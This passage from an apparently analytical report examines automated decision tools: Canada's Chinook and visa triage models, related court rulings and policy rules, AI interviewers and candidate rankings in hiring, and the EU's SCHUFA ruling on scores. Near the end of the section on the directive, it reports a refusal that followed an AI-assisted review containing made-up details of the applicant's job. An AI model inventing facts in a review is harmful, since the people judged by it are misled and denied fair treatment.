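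The officer who decides eligibility is the first to read the carpenter's application. In Chinook, that officer starts with columns for facts such as age and marital status, along with any risk indicator. An explanation of why someone's savings are in a workshop doesn't fit well in a column, so the officer has to open the documents to find it. Chinook displays a message that it doesn't replace reviewing documents, and officers can have the documents open at the same time. But the carpenter's chances, unlike the teacher's, depend on the officer reading the documents.

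### How fast and how accurate?

In December 2020 the department measured Chinook in a sample of overseas offices and found an efficiency gain of 18 to 30 per cent. If the gain is in applications processed per hour, a 10-minute review would now take between 7.7 and 8.5 minutes. The department attributes the gain to less time spent waiting for slow screens. That is plausible, but the briefing doesn't give the sample size or mention whether officers opened as many documents as before.

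IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that, with the triage models, straightforward files "can be assessed for eligibility 87% faster". This could mean that the assessment takes 13 per cent of the old time, or 53 per cent if the figure refers to an increase in speed. The total time saved also depends on how many applications qualify, and the department doesn't seem to publish the share it approves automatically. It spent about $15 million over five years on this kind of analytics, mostly on salaries, hardware and software for its data warehouse.

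Mistaken approvals are better documented. Each day, the department sends 10 per cent of Tier 1 applications to officers who don't know that the model has approved them. Nalbandian reports that the officers agreed with the model 99 per cent of the time up to February 2020. At that rate, out of 1,000 Tier 1 applications, officers would check 100 and disagree with one approval. Roughly nine of the other 900 would get an approval that an officer wouldn't have given.

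This is a sensible check because the officers judge eligibility without seeing the software's answer, unlike the professors in Texas who confirmed GRADE's scores. But the 99 per cent figure predates the department's 2022 update of the models, and it covers only one kind of mistake. It doesn't measure how many people in Tiers 2 and 3 could safely have gone through the fast route.

A similar tool handles visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that officers approve most of the applications that this tool doesn't approve. Many of those applicants may not have needed the full review they waited for, although the department couldn't necessarily have identified them in advance.

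A Director General formally approved the officers' rules and became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the system issues automatically. This makes it clear who answers for the rules, but the Director General hasn't judged the individual cases.

### Refusals that look alike

Immigration lawyers complain that refusals are hurried and standardised. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Cassandra Fultz says she routinely sees refusals that call the purpose of a trip inconsistent with a temporary stay and don't discuss the applicant's evidence. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application.

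*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines Reddit posts by applicants trying to work out why the department had refused them. One person wrote that a friend had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour stop in Canada, and that the friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The officer refused the visa partly because the friend's finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". Nobody has verified the story, but it shows how a standard reason can fit a particular trip badly.

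The department says that officers still review the information applicants submit, and that Chinook doesn't make their review less thorough. It also tells officers to write their own notes when the ready-made ones don't reflect their reasons. These statements describe how officers should work. The lawyers mostly see people whom the department has refused. Similar wording doesn't prove that an officer skipped the evidence, since many weak applications fail for the same few reasons. As with the asylum summaries, a record of which documents officers open would help show whether they review the evidence.

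No published data link Chinook to refusal rates. In its 2022 briefing "Chinook", IRCC says only that refusal and approval rates vary from year to year. Meurrens Law lists higher refusal rates among the concerns about Chinook and triage, but adds that IRCC has released too little information to confirm them.

The department could investigate this. openparliament.ca (2022) records an MP's question about why six visa offices, including Algiers, Havana and Tel Aviv, weren't using Chinook. Those offices could serve as a comparison group. Suppose refusals rose from 30 to 38 per cent in offices that adopted Chinook and from 30 to 35 per cent in the others. The estimated effect would be

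(38 − 30) − (35 − 30) = 3 percentage points.

These figures are invented, and a real comparison would be difficult because the six offices serve different applicants and the pandemic began soon after the launch. Officers' notes can record that they used Chinook, so the department could also compare individual files. That comparison could also mislead, because officers don't have to use Chinook and may choose it for simpler cases.

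Data on the effects of risk indicators would be even more useful. The department doesn't keep overall statistics on the indicators, and it won't publish the keywords because it thinks publishing them could help fraudsters. So nobody outside the department can check whether applicants with an indicator are refused more often than similar applicants without one. Ziaie Moayyed argues that a high-risk flag leads officers to look for reasons to refuse. The experiments on automation bias make this plausible, but a flag can also correctly identify a high-risk application.

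Since 2023 the department has had a machine-learning tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, that looks for patterns in confirmed misuse of its programmes. The department says the results go to risk assessment staff, not to the officers who decide applications. Those staff can order further checks, and the officer then learns what the checks found. This protects applicants better than showing officers a warning beside their name would, although it still matters whose documents the staff choose to check.

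### What the Federal Court reviews

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The court examines whether the process was fair and whether the officer's reasons justify the refusal in light of the law and the evidence, but it doesn't decide whether the person deserves a visa. If the court overturns the refusal, another officer usually has to decide the application again.

The court relies on a record of documents from the visa office, and applicants have argued that this record is incomplete without the Chinook material. The government chose the Ocran case to test that argument. According to the department, the court dismissed the application on 10 February 2022 without ruling on whether the record was complete, because the parties weren't directly disputing it.

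*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes four rulings from 2023. In Haghshenas, the court held that an officer's use of AI doesn't determine whether a refusal is reasonable. In Raja, it rejected a complaint about Chinook because the applicant had no evidence that the tool had made the officer miss something important. The applicants in Safarian and Khosravi won. In Safarian, Justice Grammond accepted that standard wording can be proper but found the officer's reasons illogical. In Khosravi, he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer only a truncated view of the application, though he didn't find that Chinook had caused the error.

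The fullest ruling on Chinook is Mehrara, from October 2024. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic stopped its work. She applied to study management in Canada and explained how the course would help her set up a new workshop. The officer did not see a "logical progression of studies and career". The Federal Court (2024) found this unreasonable because the officer hadn't explained why Mehrara's detailed evidence was unconvincing, and it sent the application to a different officer.

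Mehrara also argued that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgement and that the record should have included the material Chinook produced. Justice Battista rejected both arguments. The visa office must provide all relevant documents, but relevance depends on what the applicant is challenging. Mehrara mainly complained that the officer's reasons did not match her evidence, and the court could judge that from the evidence and the reasons alone.

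He described working notes as temporary reminders, like sticky notes, that officers write before deciding. The court reviews the reasons an officer finally gives, not those the officer considered and dropped. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, and the officer testified to not knowing what the indicators were. The spreadsheet, he said, merely combined notes and indicators with information already in the main database.

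The judge also refused to waive the presumption that officers have considered all the evidence. Applicants must show otherwise, but he thought this shouldn't be hard when an officer's reasons ignore something important. That is fair in a case like Mehrara's, where the reasons contradicted the file, but it gives less protection to someone like the carpenter. If an officer chose "insufficient funds" without opening the explanation, the court could still object that the reasons didn't address it, but it would be hard to establish whether Chinook contributed to the omission.

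The department deletes the material every day, which makes it harder to connect Chinook to a mistake. Someone who needs a deleted working note to show that connection can't obtain it, even with an order to produce it. Justice Battista warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the missing material could matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators.

The law professor Paul Daly concludes in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that judicial review isn't the best way to find out how the government uses technology, and suggests access-to-information requests and changes to legislation instead. Karas and Asadi's July 2026 survey doesn't mention any later ruling that changes the position in Mehrara. A case with a risk indicator on the file would be a stronger test.

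### Does the directive cover a spreadsheet?

Canada also has rules that apply before anyone gets a refusal. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess software that helps to make decisions about people. The department running the software completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, and in the April 2023 version a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Departments must also publish the assessment and test the system for bias.

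The visitor visa models are rated Level II, which means their impact is moderate and likely to be reversible. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for a long written answer. The department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software makes only positive decisions. The department also described bias tests and records of officers' overrides, but much of this material isn't public.

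The outside review is weaker than the directive now calls for. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the National Research Council did the review in 2018, before the directive existed, and didn't cover everything in the directive. Nalbandian adds that the council is part of the government. The council had expertise and praised the method highly, but a reviewer independent of the government would be more convincing.

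It is less clear whether the directive applies to Chinook. The 2021 version (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021) applied to tools "used to recommend or make an administrative decision". The 2023 version covers tools used to make a decision "or a related assessment", and defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces human judgement. IRCC's list of tools, *Uses of technology across the department*, still states that tools which don't recommend or make a decision need no assessment, which is close to the 2021 wording.

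The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* takes a broader view. A system can fall under the directive even if it doesn't use AI and an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include presenting an officer with information from several sources and summarising client information for officers deciding eligibility. The second example would describe a Canadian version of the Home Office's tool fairly well. By the guide's standard, Chinook seems to need an assessment. Its refusal notes generator strengthens the case, because suggesting a reason for a decision goes further than displaying an applicant's details.

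The department can argue more convincingly that Chinook is too old to fall under the directive, which applies to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Chinook was already in use by then. An older system comes under the directive if a department significantly changes what it does or whom it affects, but moving it unchanged to the cloud doesn't count. The department has been building a cloud version of Chinook but hasn't published enough about it to show whether the changes are significant.

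The department promised an assessment after a parliamentary committee recommended closer oversight. It expected to finish in autumn 2023, but its list of tools still shows the assessment as "in progress". The department could use a published assessment to explain who approves risk indicators and how long they last, without revealing the keywords.

The rules would matter more if officers began to use AI-written summaries. The department says it doesn't allow generative AI to support decisions on applications. But according to New Canadian Media, the Toronto Star reported in March 2026 that the department had refused a permanent residence applicant after an AI-assisted review that included made-up details of her job.

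### What automatic approval does to everyone else

Letting software approve applications but not reject them is a real safeguard. The program at St George's could reject people by itself, which the Canadian models can't do. The teacher and the carpenter also aren't competing for scarce places. If the model is wrong about the teacher, the main risk is giving a visa to someone who shouldn't have one.

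The two applicants still depend on the same officers' time. Suppose officers have 1,000 applications and spend six minutes on the eligibility of each, or 6,000 minutes in total. The model handles 400 routine applications, which cuts officers' time on their eligibility to 13 per cent of what it was, or 312 minutes. If staff hours stay the same, officers can spend about nine and a half minutes on each of the other 600. If the department cuts the hours instead, those applicants still get six minutes and benefit very little.

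The minister's briefing note says that automation lets officers concentrate on complex cases. Das and colleagues object that people who already look low-risk get most of the benefit, while others keep waiting. Which claim is closer to the truth depends on how officers use the time saved. Waiting times and review times for each tier would show this, but the department doesn't seem to publish them.

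Removing the routine cases also changes what officers see. Suppose they would have approved 700 of the 1,000 applications, including 396 of the 400 that the model takes. That leaves 304 they would approve among the remaining 600, so their approval rate falls from 70% to about 50%, although no applicant has changed. Officers might become more suspicious of everyone whose application they review, or they might judge each case as before. Nobody seems to have tested this.

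The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, and it doesn't tell them the triage rules or the model's analysis. The daily accuracy check also helps, because it puts 40 of the 400 routine applications back among the others without a label, so an officer can't be sure that the model passed over a particular file. The department could measure the effect on officers by randomly giving some of them more of these routine files, then comparing how often each group refuses similar complex applications.

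It also matters who counts as routine. One of the department's examples is a person whom it has approved to visit in the past 10 years. A past approval is reasonable evidence that someone will go home again, but using it also carries past decisions forward. If an officer wrongly refused the carpenter in 2019, the carpenter has no earlier visit to point to and gets closer scrutiny the next time, even if the software never refuses anyone.

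This could affect some countries more than others. In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27 per cent for French-speaking Africans, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Models that learn from past approvals can learn officers' preferences, although the committee's finding concerned officers' decisions on study permits and isn't evidence against the visitor visa models.

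The department could check for this without revealing its rules by publishing, for each nationality, the share of successful applicants whose eligibility the software approved. If the figure were 60 per cent for one country and 20 per cent for another, a much larger share of the second country's successful applicants would have needed a full review. Some of that gap might reflect real differences in the complexity of applications, but it would show which nationalities to investigate. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has yet examined whether triage produces uneven outcomes.

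Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records they can obtain have no simple note showing whether automated triage played a part. The department is expanding its use of triage and has added models for spouses and partners and for some work permits. In November 2025, it released an assessment on the Open Government Portal of a model for study permit extensions.

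## AI interviews and candidate rankings in hiring

Canada's visa software works from documents that applicants have already submitted. Some employers also use AI to interview applicants and collect new information. A person can then judge the answers, or software can score them.

### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested the first design with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, 13,557 were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent. For the remaining 13,396, the applicant could choose between the two.

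The voice agent converted the applicant's speech to text, wrote a reply with a language model and read it aloud. It followed the same guide as the human interviewers, covering up to 14 topics in 10 to 20 minutes, and could ask follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.

In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews. They had the recording, the transcript and the results of a language and reasoning test that applicants took after the interview. Recruiters judged whether each person was good enough, so applicants weren't competing for a fixed number of places.

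| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 10 more offers than human interviews did, 10 more people starting work and 8 more still in the job a month later. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than people, and 48 per cent had expected worse retention.

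The recruiters knew who had conducted each interview, so they might have been more generous to people whom the AI had interviewed. If the extra offers had gone to weaker applicants, fewer of those who accepted should have stayed, but 60 per cent of the hires in the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57 per cent in the human group. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also find no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

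Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more of the information that recruiters need. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, against five for human interviewers. Part of the gain may also come simply from letting more people finish the interview, since only those who finish go on to the test. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant seemed not to meet a requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7 per cent.

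This design leaves a fair amount of room for individual narrative, because the recruiter can listen to the applicant's own words. But when the AI had done the interview, recruiters gave the interview less weight and the language test more, so they seem to have relied less on those words.

It's less clear how much work the firm saved. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own. If an interview lasts 15 minutes, using the AI saves a recruiter those 15 minutes but roughly doubles the review time, so it saves time overall only if reviewing one of their own interviews takes less than about 15 minutes.

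After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG and a renewed research partnership. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

### Interview reports that contain scores

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied a design that gives recruiters much less to read. They ran two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the authors are affiliated. The platform's AI interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, then produces a report that rates each required skill on a four-point scale, gives an overall score from 0 to 100 and scores signs of cheating. The report also links to the video and transcript, but recruiters seldom open them.

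In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw the report or to recruiters who didn't. All the recruiters saw the résumé and an automated résumé score. Hiring managers then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from.

The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for one junior job. Only one group had to do the AI interview, and recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group.

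| Experiment | Finalists | Passed final interview, chosen without the report | Passed, chosen with the report | Difference in percentage points | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report shown or hidden | 140 | 29% | 46% | 17.5 | 1 to 34 |
| AI interview added to the process | 70 | 34% | 54% | 20.0 | −3 to 43 |

The gain of about 20 points is large but imprecise, because in the second experiment it amounts to 19 people passing instead of 12. Aka and colleagues also have no data on performance after hiring, so their results don't show whether people who pass the interview would do the job well.

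Since the reports contained scores, the gain could come from new evidence about the applicants or from having a number to rank them by. Having a number can't explain the gain by itself, because recruiters without the reports also had the résumé score. That score was not very informative. It measures keyword matches, and it could hardly separate the best applicants, since finalists chosen without the report averaged 92 and nobody scored above 96.5.

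The interview, by contrast, tested whether people could do what their résumés claimed. In the second experiment, about 21 per cent of those who completed it received the AI's lowest rating on at least one required skill they had listed. An independent software developer checked 60 of the interviews and, for 96 per cent of the skill ratings, agreed with the AI about whether the person had shown any ability.

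So the gain probably comes from new evidence, but recruiters received it as ratings. Nobody tested whether they would have made equally good choices from a transcript or a written summary. Recruiters were also unlikely to hear an applicant's good reason for a weak answer.

People with short work histories have the most to gain from the AI interview, because it gives them a chance to show what they can do. Aka and colleagues tried to predict who would pass the final interview from the platform's past records. For junior roles, a model with only conventional information ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 62 per cent of the time, and adding the AI interview raised this to 79 per cent. For other roles, the figure rose from 78 to 86 per cent.

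Applicants also have to spend time on the AI interview. In the second experiment, only a quarter of those invited completed it, and in practice recruiters ignored the rest. Aka and colleagues estimate that the recruiters' workload fell from 160 to 82 hours, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours talking to the AI, or roughly 53 hours for each hour the firm saved.

The people who drop out may be ones the employer wants. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with recorded interviews that applicants complete alone. According to Aka and colleagues, about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs took part, and requiring an AI-assessed interview of this kind cut the share who continued by about 53 per cent. The loss was greatest among women and the best-qualified applicants. At micro1, by contrast, résumé quality, education, experience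 and gender explained almost none of the dropout.

### How closely people follow biased advice

A recommendation goes further than a skill rating because it indicates whom the recruiter should choose. In the University of Washington experiment described at the start, people often followed such advice even when it favoured one racial group.

Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 shortlists from the 528 participants, for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Two of the four equally qualified men were white and the other two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, so a shortlist of three of them always had a majority from one group. These are the results for the better-paid jobs:

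| Simulated AI advice | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants' shortlist was mostly white |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on the bias of real language models, and participants reproduced it almost exactly. Participants departed from the bias only when it was extreme, and then only about one time in ten.

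Distrusting the advice gave participants limited protection against its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when severe bias matched a common stereotype, such as favouring white men for well-paid jobs. But their choices shifted by 49 per cent on average when equally severe bias went against the stereotype. They seem to have resisted the kind of bias they knew to look for. Wilson told the University of Washington that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless they were obvious.

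Taking an implicit association test before making their choices may have reduced stereotyping among participants. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people connect groups with ideas such as high status. Participants who took it first made choices that were about 13 per cent less stereotypical than those of participants who took it afterwards. The evidence is weak, because none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so if the effect is real, it probably comes from being reminded of bias.

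The participants weren't professional recruiters, and experienced admissions officers were much harder to sway with a vague score. But participants who had hired people before were no more resistant than the others. An employer that relies on human review could hide the recommendation from a random group of its recruiters and compare their shortlists with those of the other recruiters.

### An hour and a half saved, on paper

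*AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov, 2025) describes a system that both gathers evidence about applicants and ranks them. It reads their résumés, coding tasks and answers, searches for them online, and sends a recruiter the ten applicants with the highest scores. Filatova and colleagues report that the system took 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter.

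Nobody timed the two processes from start to finish. The figures come from a formula:

T = s/(qR) + i/P

Here s is the time to screen one applicant, i is the length of a technical interview, and q is the share of applicants who are suitable. R is the share of suitable applicants whom the screening selects, and P is the share of selected applicants who are suitable. Filatova and colleagues assumed that an interview lasts half an hour and that one applicant in three is suitable. The system screens 3.28 applicants an hour, and the recruiter screens 1.07.

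They tested the system on 64 applicants for a single programming job and counted the experienced recruiter's choices as correct. The recruiter had picked 21 people. The system picked 16 of them and 2 others, so R is 16/21 and P is 16/18. With these values, the formula gives about 1.76 hours, slightly more than the published figure.

The comparison favours the recruiter by treating their judgements as free of mistakes, with R and P both 1 by definition. But it also favours the system, because the formula leaves out the time a recruiter spends checking its reports. The formula also counts an hour of computing the same as an hour of someone's work. The study gives reasonable evidence that the system can imitate one recruiter for one job, but it can't establish how much time another employer would save. Filatova and colleagues built the system they tested, and they call for a larger study with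 at least five experienced recruiters judging each candidate.

The system missed 5 people, nearly a quarter of those the recruiter wanted to interview. Its scoring method may put some applicants at greater risk of being missed. The score is a weighted average of technical and "culture" fit, minus a penalty for warning signs such as long gaps in employment, incomplete profiles and a lack of supporting evidence online. A programmer who spent two years caring for a parent and keeps no public profile could lose points twice. Applicants who answer in writing instead of on video also score slightly lower, although about four in five send no video.

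Searching people's social media also raises privacy questions, which researchers have done little to study. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded for their review of recruitment AI evaluated privacy directly.

### Rankings that show their uncertainty

A list of the top ten implies that the tenth person is better than the eleventh. Often the model has no real basis for saying so. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a prototype that shows recruiters how uncertain a ranking is. The researchers, from IBM, Lancaster University and the recruitment platform Workable, tried it on real job specifications and anonymised candidate profiles:

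1. The software hides random parts of a candidate's profile and calculates the score again, many times over. This gives a range of scores for each person.
2. It draws one score per candidate from these ranges, ranks everyone and repeats the process.
3. It counts how often each candidate lands in each position. The result is a "rank set", a list of possible ranks with a probability for each.
4. It orders the main list by each candidate's average rank, and shows a second list of people whose rank is especially uncertain.

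The second list matters because ranking by average can exclude a promising candidate. Suppose a recruiter looks at the top 50. One applicant comes 45th in every simulation, while another is equally likely to come 5th or 105th. The second applicant's average rank is 55, too low for the main list, even though that person comes 5th in half of the simulations.

In tests with 1,000 candidates per job, most could not be told apart because their possible ranks overlapped. The strongest candidates formed clusters without a clear order. Nair and colleagues compared the usual ranking with the new one for 16 job adverts. If they compared lists of 50, as their set-up suggests, the two lists shared only about 13 names for a typical job.

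That doesn't prove the new list is better. Hiding parts of a profile measures how much a score depends on particular details, and a surgeon's score should fall if the software hides the medical degree. In simulated data, average ranks came closer to the true order than single scores did, but the researchers had added the random errors themselves, and nobody knows the true order of real applicants.

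Thirty recruiters, human resources staff and policymakers discussed the prototype in a half-day workshop. They liked the idea, but one pointed out that a separate list of uncertain candidates could make the people on it look doubtful, even though the uncertainty is in the model. Participants also said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews. Nair and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the display changes how much recruiters trust a ranking or whom they pick. A simpler version might group indistinguishable candidates together and leave the recruiter to read their files.

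### The same rejection at every employer

An arbitrary ranking does less damage when the next employer uses a different model. If many employers share a model, the same mistake can hurt an applicant's chances with all of them.

The pymetrics data described earlier give a realistic rejection rate of 41.8 per cent. If ten employers decide independently and each rejects 41.8 per cent of applicants, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.016 per cent. If all ten use the same model with the same inputs, that chance is 41.8 per cent, because anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all of them.

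| Applications | Rejected by all, independent decisions | Rejected by all, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 0.016% | 41.8% |

Bommasani and colleagues found that, of the real applicants who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent for all ten. That is about 250 times the table's figure for independent models, though far below the figure for a single shared model. Most positions had their own model, but 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. The models also shared inputs, since pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a migraine could be assessed on that result for most of a year.

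One would expect sensible employers to reject some of the same people, because applicants differ and employers want similar things. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and rejections were almost perfectly independent. The comparison is suggestive, but the experiment's applicants were invented and probably differed from one another less than real ones do.

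The researchers also ran every applicant through every model, and at least one model would have recommended each person. But applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The average applicant in the data had applied for 1.24 positions.

Pooled figures can also hide unfairness to groups. American regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below four-fifths in about 11 per cent of positions. Those positions received a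 quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that firms sharing a model is less harmful than it seems. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. For example, when three candidates apply to two firms that hire one person each, a given candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job, whether the firms share a random ranking or each use their own. The candidate comes last in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and misses out in 12 of the 36 combinations of separate ones.

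This is a good reply to the claim that shared models create unemployment, but it's less reassuring about who ends up unemployed. Over ten rounds of hiring, a single fixed ranking would leave out the same candidate every time, while new independent rankings each round would do so only about once in 20,000 cases. Most people would probably find one year without work much easier to bear than ten.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different models contain more information than one, although an employer could get the same benefit by combining them into a single system. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find in one shared model than in many separate ones, as it was in the St George's program. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, would instead prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening so that the same people aren't always rejected.

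### What applicants think

When PSG let applicants choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. The procedure may have nudged them towards it, because anyone who didn't decide in time got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Applicants also knew that a person would make the hiring decision, so the result is weak evidence of whether they would accept a decision made by an AI.

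Applicants who had no choice of interviewer were about equally satisfied with the AI and the human. When they rated on a ten-point scale whether they would recommend the firm to a friend, the AI group averaged 8.97 and the human group 8.84. Applicants found the AI less natural, but 3.3 per cent of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 per cent of those interviewed by a human. Only 14 per cent of those invited completed the survey, so it may have missed the most annoyed applicants. In the AI interviews, 5 per cent of applicants stopped because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7 per cent.

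According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, letting applicants choose between the AI and a human benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but puts less experienced ones at a disadvantage. People who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than people who chose a human.

Researchers don't seem to have asked applicants directly what they think of human review after an AI has rejected them. In the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, people resisted AI in job interviews because they wanted someone to recognise their circumstances, which suggests that many would want human review. Some rejected applicants have sued the software companies Workday and Eightfold.

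How much a review helps the applicant depends on what the reviewer sees. A recruiter who sees only the score and the rejection has little reason to change either, and the University of Washington participants mostly followed the AI's advice even when they could see the résumés. An employer could mix some rejected applications with new ones and have a recruiter assess them without seeing the AI's result, much as Canada's visa office does with its routine approvals. It could then tell applicants how often the recruiter disagreed with the AI.

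## Court cases and laws on when a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered who makes the decision when one company sells scores and its customers use them to choose whom to accept. The company can argue that it decides nothing, yet its customers may follow the scores closely without knowing how it calculates them. The case was about a loan, but the reasoning could apply to jobs and university places.

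### SCHUFA and the refused loan

SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders scores predicting how likely people are to repay. It sent a lender negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

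Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A court in Wiesbaden asked whether producing a score could already be such a decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges answered that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. They checked three conditions:

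1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include a calculation of someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. The decision has to affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score is too low, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases.

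The judges treated the score itself as the decision, even though a bank employee may well have signed the refusal. No person took part in producing the score, and what the bank's staff did mattered only as evidence of how much it affected people. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by the barristers at Cloisters, describes the weight that lenders gave the score as particularly important to the result.

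The judges also wanted to close a gap that would have left OQ with a right to an explanation but nobody to get it from. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA could have kept its method secret because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't have explained the method because it didn't know it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, points out that the judgment brings companies that only supply a score within Article 22.

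Article 22 is a ban that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. But an organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. People can then at least give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the SCHUFA case went back to the Wiesbaden court to settle whether German law gave the company an exception.

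The contract exception could matter a great deal to employers overloaded with applications. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, gives the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to remove irrelevant ones before it can make a shortlist. So SCHUFA doesn't outlaw automatic screening, though a rejected candidate could still ask for a person to review the decision.

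### From a credit score to a shortlist or a summary

Suppose a software company ranks 1,000 job applicants and the employer reads only the top 50. For the other 950, the ranking has much the same effect as a bad credit score. It would be odd if the company could avoid Article 22 by supplying a position in a list instead of a probability. The CJEU doesn't seem to have ruled on such a case. One difference from credit scoring is that the person in 51st place loses out because the employer stopped at 50, which the software company may not know. The company would have to find out how its customers use the list before it could tell whether it was making decisions.

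It is also unclear how much a decision must depend on a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. When lenders refuse almost everyone with a low score, that is good evidence that they rely on the score, but the same pattern is poor evidence where nearly everyone is refused anyway. The university in the randomised admissions trial turned down about 95 per cent of its applicants, so even if its officers had seen random numbers, nearly everyone with a low number would have been rejected.

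A better test is whether the same applicant would have done better with a different score. That trial measured this and found no clear effect, so although people with high scores got in far more often, the officers probably weren't drawing strongly on the score. An office that opens only files scoring 8 or more is obviously drawing strongly on it.

The SCHUFA reasoning is hard to apply to written summaries. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as reliability or performance at work. The phrase "shows a pattern of instability" evaluates an applicant, while "left the job in March 2022" does not. But even an evaluative phrase doesn't point to an outcome the way a low score does, so it would be hard to show that an unfavourable summary leads to refusal in almost all cases. A lawyer could argue that a summary determines the outcome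 when the reviewer reads nothing else, which seems right in principle but very difficult to prove.

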